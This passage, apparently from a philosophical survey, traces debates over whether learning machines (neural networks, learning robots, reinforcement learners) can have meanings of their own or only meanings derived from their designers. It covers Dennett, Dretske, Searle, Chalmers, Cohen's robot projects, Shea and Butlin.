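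Dennett had made a related point about language, which he retells in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). If Noam Chomsky is right that children are born with most of the structure of language, then biologists, not psychologists, have to explain how our species "learned" it. That is disappointing for psychologists, who can't watch a species evolve the way they watch a child learn. But being born with that structure is no obvious reason to think that the child understands any less.

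Dretske treats evolution differently because of limits on what natural selection can explain, and Nanay lists him with the philosopher Elliott Sober on this question. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a useful trait. Her brother lacks it and dies young, while she survives and has a daughter who inherits it. Sober says the daughter has the trait because of the mutation and the inheritance. Her uncle's death is irrelevant, since she would have had the trait even if he had lived. On this view, selection explains why the trait is common in the population, but not why this individual has it. When a rat learns to press a lever, by contrast, the light's connection with food explains a change in that rat.

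The distinction is real, though it is hard to believe that so much depends on it. Suppose an engineer builds a thousand robots with different random weights, keeps the one that manages to recharge itself and scraps the rest. The survivor's weight never changed, so by Sober's reasoning the scrapping of the others doesn't explain why it has that weight. Now suppose a single robot tries a thousand weights one after another and keeps the one that worked. This robot has learned, at least in a crude way, and its success explains its weight. Dretske's account can give the second robot a meaning of its own and deny it to the first, although the same test produced the same weight in both. (He could add that the engineer did the choosing in the first case, but a hazard in the room that destroyed every robot with a flat battery would do as well.)

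Dennett thinks such distinctions rest on "origin chauvinism", the mistake of thinking that a thing's origin gives it some further inner quality. Only wine from a certain estate counts as genuine Château Plonque, and there may be good legal reasons for that rule, but a perfect imitation tastes exactly as good. Dretske had drawn the opposite lesson from money, since a perfect $100 bill made in somebody's basement is still a fake. Neither comparison settles the dispute, which is over whether meaning is more like being genuine or more like tasting good. Dennett also gives history a larger role than his wine example suggests. He held that whether the coin detector's first acceptance in Panama meant anything depended on why the detector was there. He would say that this is only a matter of how best to talk, but history still makes one way of talking better than another.

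In the discussion that followed Dennett's talk on Cog, Dretske asked whether being situated in an environment mattered, since Dennett seemed to have said both that an exact duplicate outside any environment would be conscious and that an environment was essential. Dennett answered that even an atom-for-atom duplicate would have to be somewhere, and that it is situated as soon as it acts. This makes the second Cog easier for Dretske to accept, because it would soon have a history of its own, but he and Dennett still disagree about its first movement.

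Dennett's deeper complaint was that Dretske wanted learning to produce systems in which meaning itself helps to explain behavior. In his 1993 reply, Dennett denies that any such systems exist, human or otherwise. In his view there are only better and worse approximations, just as some bearings have less friction than others but none is frictionless. The trained bird that avoids harmless butterflies is a good example of such an approximation. But Dretske needs only a past correlation to explain how the bird came to avoid them, which doesn't require the bird to track meanings perfectly.

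### Whether genes have any meaning to lend

The drink machine's state gets its meaning from what the franchise holder in Panama thinks about quarter-balboas, but a gene has no thoughts. Nanay observes that most biologists would be scandalized by talk of "the intentionality of natural selection", because selection works without a plan. Dennett agreed that selection has no foresight and only filters what chance supplies, but he answered that engineers are often not much better. Some habitually adopt whatever solution occurs to them, while others have brilliant insight into why a design will work, so he saw only differences of degree between an engineer and natural selection.

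That reply is about how good a designer is, but the objection is about whether the designer represents anything, as even a dull engineer does in knowing what a quarter is. von Bülow (2014) rejects Dennett's view that we can fully understand natural selection only from the intentional stance. He agrees that a purely physical description would miss real patterns in evolution, but he argues that attributing beliefs to Mother Nature adds nothing to the explanation. We can say that she simply does what she "desires", and we can credit selection with design only in the minimal sense that it fulfills its "function". If so, evolution may have shaped our capacity for belief without having any contents to pass on.

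Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa find four claims in Dennett's discussion: human intentionality isn't original, all of it is derived, nothing has original intentionality, and there is no real distinction between original and derived intentionality. They argue that Dennett establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims are also hard to reconcile. If there is no distinction between the two kinds, it makes little sense to say that people have only one of them. And if genes are unmeant meaners, they have a meaning that nothing gave them, so genes do have original intentionality.

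In a comment on the blog post *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), which discusses the hypothesis that a mind can extend into things like notebooks, Adams argues that Dennett confuses causal derivation with what Adams calls semantic derivation, in which one mind imposes its own meaning on a symbol in another. Evolution caused the first mind on earth, but no earlier mind existed to impose a meaning on it. Adams and Aizawa therefore hold that its content was entirely underived, and complain that Dennett "nowhere comes to grips" with the problem of a lone thinker.

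The post also quotes a short argument from Haugeland, whom Dennett had counted as an ally. Haugeland compares derived intentionality to the image in a photocopy, which must ultimately come from something that isn't a copy. Dennett's best reply may be the one the post suggests for him, that adopting the intentional stance toward something never creates meaning, original or derived, but only gives us a useful way to talk about real patterns in the world. If so, there is no derived meaning whose source needs explaining. But Dennett would then have to give up the claim that people's intentionality is derived, and with it the comparison with maps and shopping lists as he stated it.

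Dennett's opponents Adams and Aizawa concede, according to Menary (2010), that derived and underived content differ only in how a state acquires them. This makes it harder to say why the difference should matter to thinking, and it invites the charge of origin chauvinism. They may have conceded too much, because the colors on the forester's map also differ from the forester's belief in what would later change their meaning. A new color key is enough to change what the colors mean, but not what the belief means.

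### Nanay's biological objections

Nanay doubts that human and machine intentionality are on a par. He argues that our intentionality can't be derived from natural selection if selection doesn't help to explain it, and Sober's argument suggests that it doesn't. Dennett could reply that he is talking about the human population and not about any one person. Nanay accepts this, but thinks Sober's view that selection only eliminates and never creates is a problem for populations as well. Karen Neander has argued that selection does help to explain traits when changes accumulate over generations, and Nanay has defended a similar view. He therefore claims only that Dennett's argument rests on a controversial assumption.

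He also argues that one thing isn't derived from another just because the other helps explain it. Nanay's shirt is white partly because he didn't drip coffee on it that morning, but its color isn't derived from his care with the coffee. Calling a computer's intentionality derived means that the programmer's work is sufficient to explain it, or at least to explain what the computer's states are supposed to do. Dennett needs natural selection to be sufficient in the same way to explain our intentionality.

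Nanay thinks it can't be. When someone designs a corkscrew to open bottles, that very corkscrew, or another of the same type, has the function of opening bottles. But selection acted on the hearts of my ancestors, and the function we want to explain belongs to my heart. We need some reason to count them as the same type of thing, and Nanay considers three:

- They have the same function. This is circular, because function is what we are trying to explain.
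- They have the same shape or structure. This fails because a malformed heart is still a heart, and a fish's heart has a different structure from a crocodile's.
- Copies of the same genes produced them. This makes an eagle's wing the same type of thing as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

Counting only recent ancestors might exclude the amphibian, but an eagle's eyes count as the same type as the amphibian's eyes, which are just as old as its forelimbs. The difference is that selection kept favoring eyes for seeing, while it began to favor forelimbs for flying. Nanay concludes that what counts as recent depends on function, so the circularity remains.

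This objection is weaker than it looks, because we can describe the history of the eagle's wing without first deciding what type of thing it is. The genes behind it are copies of genes that have recently survived because the limbs they built were good for flying. If having a function just is having a history like that, as many defenders of teleosemantics believe, the description isn't circular, though someone still has to say how far back "recently" goes. If the objection worked, it would also count against Papineau's explanation of why a vervet monkey's call means "eagle", which doesn't treat the monkey's meanings as borrowed. Nanay's point about sufficiency is more useful and has a consequence for machines that learn.

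### Whether designers own what a machine learns

People choose a learning machine's sensors, so it can learn only about things that affect those sensors. They also choose what counts as a reward and how rewards change its weights. A critic can therefore say that training is just an indirect way of writing a program, and that whatever the machine learns still belongs to the people who set it up.

The small robot described earlier charges its battery by pushing a panel. Its engineer wants it to respond to a lamp, but has wired the charger wrongly, so the panel works only when a radiator is on. The robot also has a heat sensor, and after three recharges this sensor drives the arm instead of the light sensor. The engineer chose every part of the robot but never thought about the radiator.

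On the causal reading of "derived", as Horst defined it, a state gets its meaning from something else that has the same meaning. The heat sensor's state isn't derived from the engineer in this sense. The engineer's decisions helped to cause it, but nobody had a thought about the radiator for the robot to inherit. An anonymous comment on the 2009 post makes the general point, using a similar definition of Haugeland's. A person's concept of a horse presumably depends on perceptual states with contents of their own, but none of them means "horse", so the concept doesn't get its content from them. In the same way, an engineer's thoughts about voltages and learning rates can help to produce a state about something else.

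Some training does pass on content that the trainers already had. If people label thousands of pictures "dog", and a network develops a state that responds to dogs, that state is causally derived from their concept. But the child's belief about whales is causally derived from a teacher's in the same way, so the objection, though correct about such networks, doesn't distinguish them from pupils.

On the other reading, a state's meaning consists in what someone does with it. This can be tested as it was with the coin detector, by keeping the machine the same, changing its owners' purposes and seeing whether its mistakes change. Suppose a museum buys the radiator robot as a moving sculpture and wants it to wave its arm at visitors. A visitor's warmth sets off the heat sensor and the arm pushes, but the battery doesn't charge. The robot has done well by the museum's standard, but something has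 gone wrong by the standard of what made heat move its arm in the first place. The coin detector had only its owners' standard, so when their purposes changed, there was no other standard by which it could still be mistaken.

Both standards can apply to the robot's state. Another comment on the post quotes Andy Clark, who argues that the words in a notebook may need some interpretation and still gain intrinsic content through their role in a larger system. If this is possible for written words, the museum's use of the robot doesn't prevent its state from having a meaning that the museum didn't give it.

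A critic may reply that the second standard is also the engineer's, because the engineer decided that recharging should strengthen a connection. With a different reward, the same push might have counted as a success. This is a strong objection, but Dennett's comparison helps answer it. Evolution made sugar rewarding without anyone choosing it, and what children learn about sweets is still theirs. The reward also does not depend on the engineer's continuing to care. If the engineer died, or came to want the robot's battery to stay flat, recharging would still strengthen connections. The critic has a better case when people give each reward according to their own opinions, as human raters of language models do, because success in training then consists in their approval.

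Nanay's test gives a similar result. He requires the programmer's work to be sufficient to explain what a computer's states are supposed to do. Two identical robots placed in different rooms, one where the panel works with the lamp and one where it works with the radiator, will end up with different states doing different jobs. Their design is the same, so it can't be sufficient to explain the difference. Nanay says that the usual way to defend machines, denying that their intentionality is derived, looks increasingly promising now that some systems acquire impressive capacities without built-in routines.

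Dennett expected Cog's builders to find this out in practice. Since Cog was to redesign itself as far as possible, he thought they would probably lose the authority of people who can say "I made it, so I know what it is supposed to do". Suppose they set Cog up to say "it's green" in a certain state and, after some learning, it says this in a state that only resembles the original one. Dennett answered "Maybe" to the question of whether the words would then mean something different.

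Although the designer objection fails, a state can be free of its designers' purposes and still have no definite meaning. The radiator robot's state might mean that the radiator is on, that the room is warm or that the panel will work. Dennett would say that once we have described the robot's history and habits, there is no further fact about which of these is right. Millikan, who agrees with him about the importance of natural selection, thinks he exaggerates the problem. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* she argues that what selection or learning has selected for is often somewhat indeterminate, but only locally and within fairly narrow limits. The robot fits her description quite well. It may be impossible to say whether its state is about the radiator or the warmth, but it is not about the lamp, the only thing its engineer wanted it to notice.

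## 1990–2002: Neural networks and learning robots put the account to work

Searle aimed the Chinese Room at programs that manipulate symbols by written rules. By 1990, many AI researchers were training neural networks instead. Nobody writes a trained network's rules, so it was unclear whether his argument still applied.

### Swapping elephants for apples

Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, argued that neural networks are less vulnerable to the Chinese room argument than older programs. He calls the older programs symbolic, because the units they operate on are also the units that are supposed to mean something. A symbolic program's description of a circus might contain the symbol ELEPHANT, which the program moves around as a single unit. If the programmer replaced ELEPHANT everywhere with APPLE, the program would run exactly as before, so nothing about the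 symbol itself ties it to elephants.

A typical neural network computes at one level and represents at another. The computation operates on single nodes and weights, which nobody expects to mean anything, while a pattern of activity across many nodes represents, for example, an elephant. Chalmers calls such networks subsymbolic. The distinction doesn't depend on hardware, since most networks run on ordinary computers. A network with a single node for each concept still counts as symbolic.

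Chalmers distinguishes a network's patterns from the pattern of, say, eight bits that a computer uses to store ELEPHANT. He argues that a computer always moves those bits together, so any other eight would do as well, whereas each node in a network has effects of its own. A small network might represent an elephant by the pattern 1-1-0, a rhinoceros by 1-0-0 and a canary by 0-0-1, and recommend a strong floor whenever the first node is on. If someone swaps the patterns for elephant and canary, the network will recommend a strong floor for the canary. Giving the first node's job to the third would fix this, but the network would then no longer recommend a strong floor for the rhinoceros. The overlap between the elephant and rhinoceros patterns is also useful, because what the network learns about elephants tends to carry over to rhinoceroses.

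Chalmers therefore weakens Searle's premise that syntax does not suffice for semantics, claiming only that syntax at one level never suffices for semantics at that same level. He thinks the original premise is false because a brain also follows rules at its lowest level, the laws of physics, and yet it has thoughts. Searle would presumably answer that obeying physical laws is not the same as running a program. But the weaker premise seems to capture what is persuasive about the Chinese room.

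The particular pattern matters less than Chalmers suggests. If someone swaps the first and third nodes throughout the little network, along with their weights, the pattern for the elephant becomes 0-1-1 and the network behaves as before. What matters is how each pattern resembles and differs from the others. Chalmers allows that symbols in the older programs might also get content from their relations to one another, and considers this their most promising defense. Networks may therefore have only an advantage of degree.

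Chalmers's argument also uses Searle's notion of content. Searle held that a brain in a vat could have the same thoughts as an ordinary brain, so content in his sense does not depend on a thinker's surroundings. Dretske's kind of content depends on them, so a network's internal structure alone cannot show that the network has it.

### The Chinese gym

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) responds to neural networks with a variation on his Chinese room. He imagines a gym full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network's nodes and connections. With the right adjustments, the gym gives correct answers to Chinese questions, but Searle says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

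The ignorance of the men in the Chinese gym proves little, since no single nerve cell understands Chinese either. In the original room, Searle could have the man memorize everything, so that the whole system was inside him, but nobody in the gym does the whole job. Searle's better argument is that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can. So one man with a rule book could do the gym's work step by step, and if doing the computations would not be enough for him to understand Chinese, it is not enough for the gym either. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, rejects both this adaptation of the room and another that Searle used against networks.

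Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who favored brain-like networks, had suggested that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack. Searle agreed that this was possible but said it would have nothing to do with computation. In *Could a Machine Think?*, a companion piece to Searle's article, Churchland and Churchland (1990) accept that Searle's Chinese room understands no Chinese, but they deny that this shows what symbol manipulation can never do. They compare it to a dark room in which a man waves a magnet. According to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and the magnet produces such waves. The room stays dark because the man waves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but in the 1860s the darkness might have looked like a refutation of Maxwell.

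The comparison shows that a room can seem to lack something without that refuting a theory of what the thing is. But Maxwell had a theory that explained why the room looked dark. Defenders of networks likewise need a theory of what would give the gym content. On Dretske's theory, it doesn't matter that the gym and the man with the rule book compute the same function, because two machines can do so and still differ in how they came to compute it.

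### Harnad's learned categories

The psychologist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how a machine's symbols could have a meaning that no observer supplies, and called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters after another without learning what any of them means. Harnad proposed that a few basic symbols must be names for categories that the system has learned to recognize with its senses. It would store sensory images, learn which features distinguish horses from other things, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has them. He thought neural networks were well suited to this learning. Other symbols could then get their meaning from the basic ones. A system that can recognize horses and stripes can learn from a description that a zebra is a striped horse, and then recognize a zebra the first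 time it sees one.

Chalmers points out that "grounding" covers two projects. One connects a representation with the world, so that dogs trigger the state that represents dogs, and the other gives the representation enough internal structure to carry content by itself. He also thinks Harnad was too quick to conclude that no purely computational system can understand, because patterns across a network's nodes might have meaning even if the individual nodes don't.

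Windridge and Thill (2018) report that robotics researchers often give Harnad's idea as their reason for putting a program in a body. Windridge and Thill think a body does more than ground symbols.

If mules also trigger a learned category for horses, the category's symbol may mean "horse or mule", unless a teacher's concept sets the standard for correct use. The same problem arises for the structure that Dretske's child develops for birds.

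### Bacon, ham and baritones

In most networks, the people who train them explicitly supply the concepts. Ressler (2003), in *Connectionism and the Intentionality of the Programmer*, describes a network that receives readings from smell sensors and has three output nodes, for bacon, ham and pork chops. The programmer decides that node A will stand for bacon, collects readings from samples of bacon, and adjusts the weights until A responds to them. Paul Churchland had said that a similar network for recognizing faces develops rudimentary concepts of its own. Ressler objects that the programmer projects concepts onto such a network, first by assigning a meaning to each output and then by training the network until its outputs match those meanings.

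He concedes that training gives the assignment some basis inside the network, which a symbol in an ordinary program lacks. But he notes that adding a fourth meat to the outputs could change all the weights, so whatever concept of bacon the network has depends on which alternatives the programmer happened to list. A network for classifying moral acts might also, by coincidence, end up with exactly the same weights, and nothing inside the two networks would make one about pork and the other about morals.

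The programmer's contributions don't all matter equally. Naming the node has no effect on the network, and if everyone forgot the name, A would still respond to bacon. Choosing the categories and supplying the answers do shape the weights, but teachers shape what children learn in the same way. Like Haugeland's number puzzle, the coincidence of weights is a problem for anyone who thinks internal structure is enough for content, but not for Dretske, because one network learned from smells and the other from descriptions of acts.

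Nobody tells a self-organizing network what its outputs should be, so it seems to avoid the programmer's labels. When a smell comes in, the output node that responds most strongly suppresses the others, and the network strengthens the connections that produced that response. After many samples, one node, A, may respond only to bacon. Ressler agrees that the network does much of the work itself. He also thinks raw sensor readings no more carry the programmer's meaning into the network than a nose carries someone else's meaning into a person's thoughts. But someone still has to discover that A responds to bacon. If an engineer replaced the smell sensors with microphones, A might respond to baritone voices instead, and nothing in the network would register the difference.

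Ressler concludes that such a network escapes the problem only in part, since its outputs still need an interpreter. But an engineer who finds out what node A responds to does not give the node a meaning, any more than a biologist gives a meaning to a cell in a frog's eye by finding out what it responds to. The network's real weakness is that nothing depends on its outputs. If a strip of bacon sets off the node that usually responds to ham, this is a mistake only for someone who wants to distinguish the two. In Dretske's terms, the nodes may be indicators, but nothing has recruited them. For the network's categories to be its own, they would have to guide something it does.

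### A robot that sorts its own experiences

Robots can meet that requirement, though acting in the world is clearly not enough. In 1990 Bill Grundy, a Stanford student, helped program Flakey, a wheeled robot with sonars and a video camera. At a family day, Flakey told children that it was six years old and asked their ages, and they answered and tried to keep talking to it. Grundy knew how the robot worked and was unimpressed. In his undergraduate thesis, *Making a Thinking Robot*, which names Dretske as his professor, Grundy (1991) asked what Flakey would need in order to have beliefs. People could easily assign meanings to its states, but he thought a belief must represent something for the robot itself.

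The computer scientist Paul Cohen and his colleagues at the University of Massachusetts tried to build a robot with states of that kind. In *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, Cohen and Beal (1999) discuss a medical program that receives "stiff neck" and "headache" and prints "meningitis". The words mean something to its users but almost nothing to the program, and only people can check whether its conclusions make sense. A system with what Cohen and Beal call natural semantics instead acquires and maintains its own meanings. For example, a robot trying to reach an object might plan to turn its wheels in opposite directions. It would spin on the spot, and since it can compare the result with its goal, nobody would have to tell it that the plan was bad.

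They argue for the second sort of system mostly because it would take less engineering work. They accept that a determined engineer could duplicate what a robot learns for any particular task, but they doubt there are enough engineers in the world to write down everything people understand. Dretske objects to the engineer's version because its meanings would be borrowed even if the engineer got everything right.

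Cohen and Beal think reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards how good each state is, could produce at least rudimentary meanings of this kind. They find it "terribly ironic" that engineers mostly use it to do the opposite: when a system learns something they don't want, they adjust the reward signal, the set of states and other settings until its outputs satisfy them. This is a fair complaint about engineering practice, but it doesn't show that the final system lacks meanings of its own, because its rewards still explain why its states lead to the actions they do. However, the more the engineers adjust the system, the more its rewards merely reflect their opinion of its outputs.

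The team's robot was a Pioneer 1, a small wheeled machine with a camera, sonar and a gripper. They gave it short programs for moving, turning and opening the gripper, along with something like curiosity, a drive to explore whatever it did not recognize or had not done recently. As it moved around, it recorded about 40 sensor values ten times a second. Cohen, Oates and colleagues, in *Robot Baby 2001*, describe what happened to the record:

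1. People cut it by hand into episodes, such as approaching an object or crashing into one, but did not label them.
2. A program compared every pair of episodes by dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time to find the best match. Suppose a sensor reads 1, 2, 3 as the robot passes a cup, and 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 when it passes at half the speed. Stretching the first series makes the two identical. No amount of stretching will turn 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1.
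3. The program grouped similar episodes into clusters.
4. It chose the most central episode in each cluster as a prototype.

Matt Schmill, a doctoral student on the project, then turned the prototypes into planning operators. The robot learned rules that gave the probability that an action would take it from one state to another. When the conditions for an action were not met, it looked for a sequence of other actions that would bring them about. Engineers had not chosen these goals. The robot also used the data from each action to revise its prototypes and rules, so it planned more often and more reliably with experience.

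The researchers took their definition of meaning from Dretske. In their summary, a state is a meaningful representation if it indicates some condition, has the function of indicating it, and got that function through learning. They set the learning condition aside as contentious, since the representations they studied were learned anyway, and they took the function condition to mean that the indicator must guide action. A second clustering program, based on how often one sensor state followed another, produced clusters that agreed closely with human judgment. But the robot had never used these clusters to decide what to do, so the researchers would not say the clusters meant anything to it.

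The prototypes that the robot used for planning are much better candidates for original intentionality. A rule connects a state with an action because of what followed that action in the robot's own experience, and when the predicted result does not occur, the rule has failed by a standard the robot itself uses. Unlike in Dretske's account of recruitment, the robot sorted its experiences into categories first and found uses for them later. Cohen and colleagues admit that this order is "almost certainly wrong", since the point of a representation is to inform action, but it led them to suspect that some categories are useful for many different actions.

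The prototypes still represent rather little. A prototype of rolling past a cup records how the sensor values change, but no part of it stands for the cup, so the robot could not use it to obey "Turn toward the cup". Similarly, Cohen and Beal say the robot knows how its sensors react when it drives into a wall but has no concept of a wall.

### Words, and what people still supplied

Tim Oates, who co-wrote *Robot Baby 2001*, used a program called PERUSE to connect words with objects. The program received speech with recurring words but no markers for where each word began, along with descriptions of the objects in view. From these it learned, for example, the sound of "square" and that people tend to say it when an object's height and width are nearly equal.

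Oates defined the meaning of a word W as a probability. If x is the ratio of height to width, the meaning of "square" is:

Pr(an utterance contains W | the utterance is about the ratio, and the ratio is x)

This probability is highest when x is close to 1, and no strict definition of a square object is needed. But a learner doesn't know what an utterance is about. It can only observe how often it hears W when the ratio is x, whether the speaker is talking about shape, color or something else. PERUSE estimates the first probability from this observed frequency. A robot could use these learned meanings to follow commands that people spoke to it. The meanings also made it possible to translate words among three languages: Mandarin, German and English.

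Cohen and colleagues say that people specified how the system would represent things, while the contents and their connection with action were learned. The division of labor was roughly this:

| Ability | What people supplied | What the programs learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting experiences | Sensors, basic movements, episode boundaries, the method of comparison | Which episodes are alike, and a prototype for each kind |
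| Planning | The planning method and the drive to explore | What each action is likely to lead to in each state |
| Understanding words | Routines that pick out objects and measure them, speech with recurring words | The sound of each word and the features that go with it |

The most serious difficulty is that the episodes were cut by hand, and whoever chose where each one began and ended had already partly decided what counted as one event. The robot's clusters agreed very well with those of a human judge, and the researchers took this as a sign that the robot divides up its experience much as people do. But the agreement shows only that the program and the judge grouped ready-made episodes in similar ways. It does not show that the robot would have found the same episodes by itself.

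The team was working on a program to find the boundaries. It relies on two clues. What comes next is fairly easy to predict within a familiar sequence but harder to predict at its end, and sequences that cross a boundary tend to be rare. They tested the program on the opening of George Orwell's *1984* with the spaces and punctuation removed. It found 71 percent of the word boundaries and both ends of 49 percent of the words, but 28 percent of the boundaries it proposed were wrong. It did less well on the robot's own records. The meaningful stretches there averaged more than 60 readings, compared with about five letters in Orwell's words, and most sequences that long occur only once.

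### Cohen and Litch against Dretske's distinction

In *What are contentful mental states?*, Cohen and Litch (1999) examined Dretske's theory in light of this work. They found the theory attractive in many ways but argued that it relies on a distinction between kinds of representations that researchers studying robots cannot maintain in practice.

The distinction is most likely between representations that got their function from the system's own learning and those that got it some other way, for instance from an engineer. Two years later, Cohen and colleagues cited the 1999 paper when they wrote that Dretske's learning requirement cannot survive as a criterion for contentful mental states. Dretske's own classification fits this reading. In *Explaining Behavior* he sorted representations into three types. The first type, such as the colors on a map, indicates nothing by itself. The second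 type, such as a fuel gauge, does indicate something, but people gave it that job. The third type gets its job from how the system itself developed and uses the indicator. The robots give reason to doubt the line between the second type and the third.

The robots do make that line hard to draw. When one of them learns "square", an engineer has written the routine that measures height and width, and experience connects the measurement with a sound, so the result is partly built in and partly learned. A robot's makers could record every line of code and every change that learning made, which nobody could do for an infant, but the line would still be hard to draw because both the engineer and the robot's experience contributed to the same state.

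Dretske could answer by considering each connection separately. The engineer's design explains why the robot measures the ratio of height to width, and what the robot heard explains why it connects "square" with a ratio of 1 rather than 3. If the people around it had used the word for tall, thin blocks, the same programs would have connected it with a different ratio. Likewise, different floors or obstacles would have produced different planning rules. So the distinction survives, but it separates what the engineer and the robot's experience each contribute to a state, rather than sorting states into two kinds. Dretske would have to accept that a state's meaning can be partly the robot's own, and that there may be no sharp boundary between a gauge and a belief.

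Cohen and colleagues reject Dretske's learning requirement, but they also need another way to exclude the cases it was meant to rule out. They acknowledge that without it, the definition admits states that are meaningful to an engineer but not to the program, and that Dretske added learning partly to exclude these. A thermostat's metal strip, for example, reliably indicates the temperature and controls a heater. They still treat learning as a practical goal, because building meanings by hand takes so much work, but this gives them no reason to say that the strip's meaning is any less its own than a prototype's.

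Cohen and Litch also complained that Dretske fails to distinguish representations with different kinds of content. The robots' prototype of rolling past a cup and their learned meaning of "square" both guide what they do, so both satisfy Dretske's conditions. But the first captures only how an episode registers on the sensors, while the second picks out a feature of an object. Dretske could reply that he was explaining what makes a state a representation, and that sorting representations into kinds is a further task. But a robot could still meet all his conditions, including the one about learning, without having a thought about a wall.

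## 2018–2024: Deep networks and reinforcement learners

Dretske worked out his account mainly for animals that learn from rewards. Artificial networks can also learn from examples that people have labeled, or by predicting their own next input. Engineers often stop the training and then run the network with fixed weights. Philosophers who applied Dretske's ideas to such systems had to decide which kinds of learning can give a state a meaning, and whether the learning has to continue.

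### Functions from feedback

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) starts from the idea that correct representations explain a system's successes and incorrect ones explain its failures. He defines success in terms of what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it robustly, meaning from various starting points and despite disturbances, and if a suitable history explains why the system tends to produce it. Such a history could involve natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome having helped to keep an organism alive.

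Suppose a woman in an experiment earns points by pressing the F key whenever she sees a certain picture. She soon presses it reliably, and the points she has earned explain why. Shea doesn't think we also have to explain why points motivate her. A rat can likewise learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centers of its brain. Its lever pressing acquires a new function in the same way, although it helps neither the rat's survival nor its chances of having offspring. Learning can therefore create functions that don't depend on what was useful in evolution.

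This means that a machine with no evolutionary past can have functions. Shea imagines that an earthquake hits an engineer's workshop and throws together a machine that rolls along the workbench and always stops at the same spot. If some random event makes it stop elsewhere, it hasn't failed, because it was never supposed to stop at either place. He also describes a machine whose setting changes at random until the machine happens to reach a power source and recharge, which fixes the setting. This machine has learned where to stop, so stopping anywhere else is a failure. On this view, the robot whose engineer typed in a weight of 0.875 by accident would start to have functions once recharging had affected its weight.

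Shea also counts as functions the outcomes that engineers design a machine to produce. An engineer could build a robot that reliably finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up, which no robot could learn to do from feedback. But designed functions depend on the engineer's thoughts, so Shea doesn't treat them as a source of underived content. Most trained networks have both designed and learned functions, because the engineers who want a certain outcome also arrange the feedback. Any underived content in these networks would therefore have to come from the feedback.

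The engineers supply that feedback too, but this needn't make the result theirs, as with teachers and pupils. Shea gives the example of a child who learns to clap because a parent smiles. Making the parent smile is then a function of the child's clapping, although the parent supplied all the feedback.

### What a node in the middle represents

Shea applies the theory to ALCOVE, a small network from 1992 that sorts objects into categories. Its input nodes respond to features such as size and brightness, each node in the middle layer responds to one object, and the output nodes respond to the categories A and B. Shea supposes that someone has trained the network to put each object into the correct box, A or B. Training replaces weights that lead to wrong placements and keeps those that lead to right ones, so putting A objects into box A becomes a task function.

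Suppose one of the middle nodes responds to a certain blue mug, which belongs in category A. When the node is active, each of the following is more likely than usual:

- certain input nodes are active;
- the object has the mug's shape and color;
- the object is the mug;
- the object has the features typical of category A;
- the object belongs to category A;
- the object will end up in box A.

An indicator theory has trouble choosing among these. By Shea's rule, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system performs its task. If the node represents the mug, we can explain the network's success in three steps. The network detects features, recognizes the object and then assigns it to a category. If the node represented category A, the middle step would duplicate the last, and we would miss part of how the network works.

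Shea also offers a test in which we ask which correlation would improve performance most if it were stronger and harm it most if it were weaker. For the output nodes, the answer is the correlation with the category. For the middle nodes, the test gives a tie, because confusing the mug with another object in category A does no harm. Shea breaks the tie by asking which content better explains what the network does.

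Dennett could take this as a sign that meaning still depends partly on interpreters, because people decide which explanations are better. Shea answers that any interests involved are in causal explanation, not in finding meanings. This improves on Dretske's concession that people choose which possibilities to ignore. If causal explanation depends on our interests, so do geology and medicine, and the meaning of ALCOVE's nodes is no less objective than the findings of those sciences.

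Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness and limits his theory to simpler states, such as those that guide a reaching arm, so he doesn't claim that ALCOVE has beliefs. Dretske did try to explain beliefs and desires, and modern networks pose problems for that attempt.

### Labels and rewards

Dretske held that when an animal learns to respond to something because an inner state indicates it, the state is a thought and the response is an action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this would make AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, an agent. AlexNet learned from labeled images to assign each image to one of a thousand categories. A certain pattern of activity now occurs when the image shows a panda, and that pattern causes the output "panda". Training kept the weights that connect the pattern to the output because the pattern occurred when the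 image showed a panda. This meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, without pursuing a goal.

(Dretske might have resisted the example for another reason. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, on the grounds that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks five years earlier.)

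Butlin thinks reinforcement learning has the missing element. AlexNet is trained on labels that give the right answer, and its answers have no effect on which image comes next. A reinforcement learner is trained only on a numerical reward, and its outputs affect the situations it will face. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

One of Butlin's examples is a network that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It used Q-learning, in which the system estimates how much total reward will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. This estimate is Q(s, a). After each action, the system adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error:

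R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action available there. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot in a corridor can press a button, which earns 1 point and ends the trial, or open a door, which earns nothing. Using a charger behind the door earns 10 points and also ends the trial. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. When the robot first uses the charger, the error is 10, so the estimate for the charger rises to 5. The next time the robot opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the button can never go above 1, so the robot now prefers the door, although opening it has never earned a point.

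Butlin calls such behavior instrumental. On his view, a system is an agent if it has learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to their consequences. Most reinforcement learners qualify, whether they pass credit back from later rewards or learn a model of their surroundings and use it to look ahead. A planning program doesn't qualify if a programmer supplied its model, because it hasn't learned. Nor does a network that learned from labeled examples to copy a reinforcement learner's every move, because its training wasn't sensitive to the consequences of those moves.

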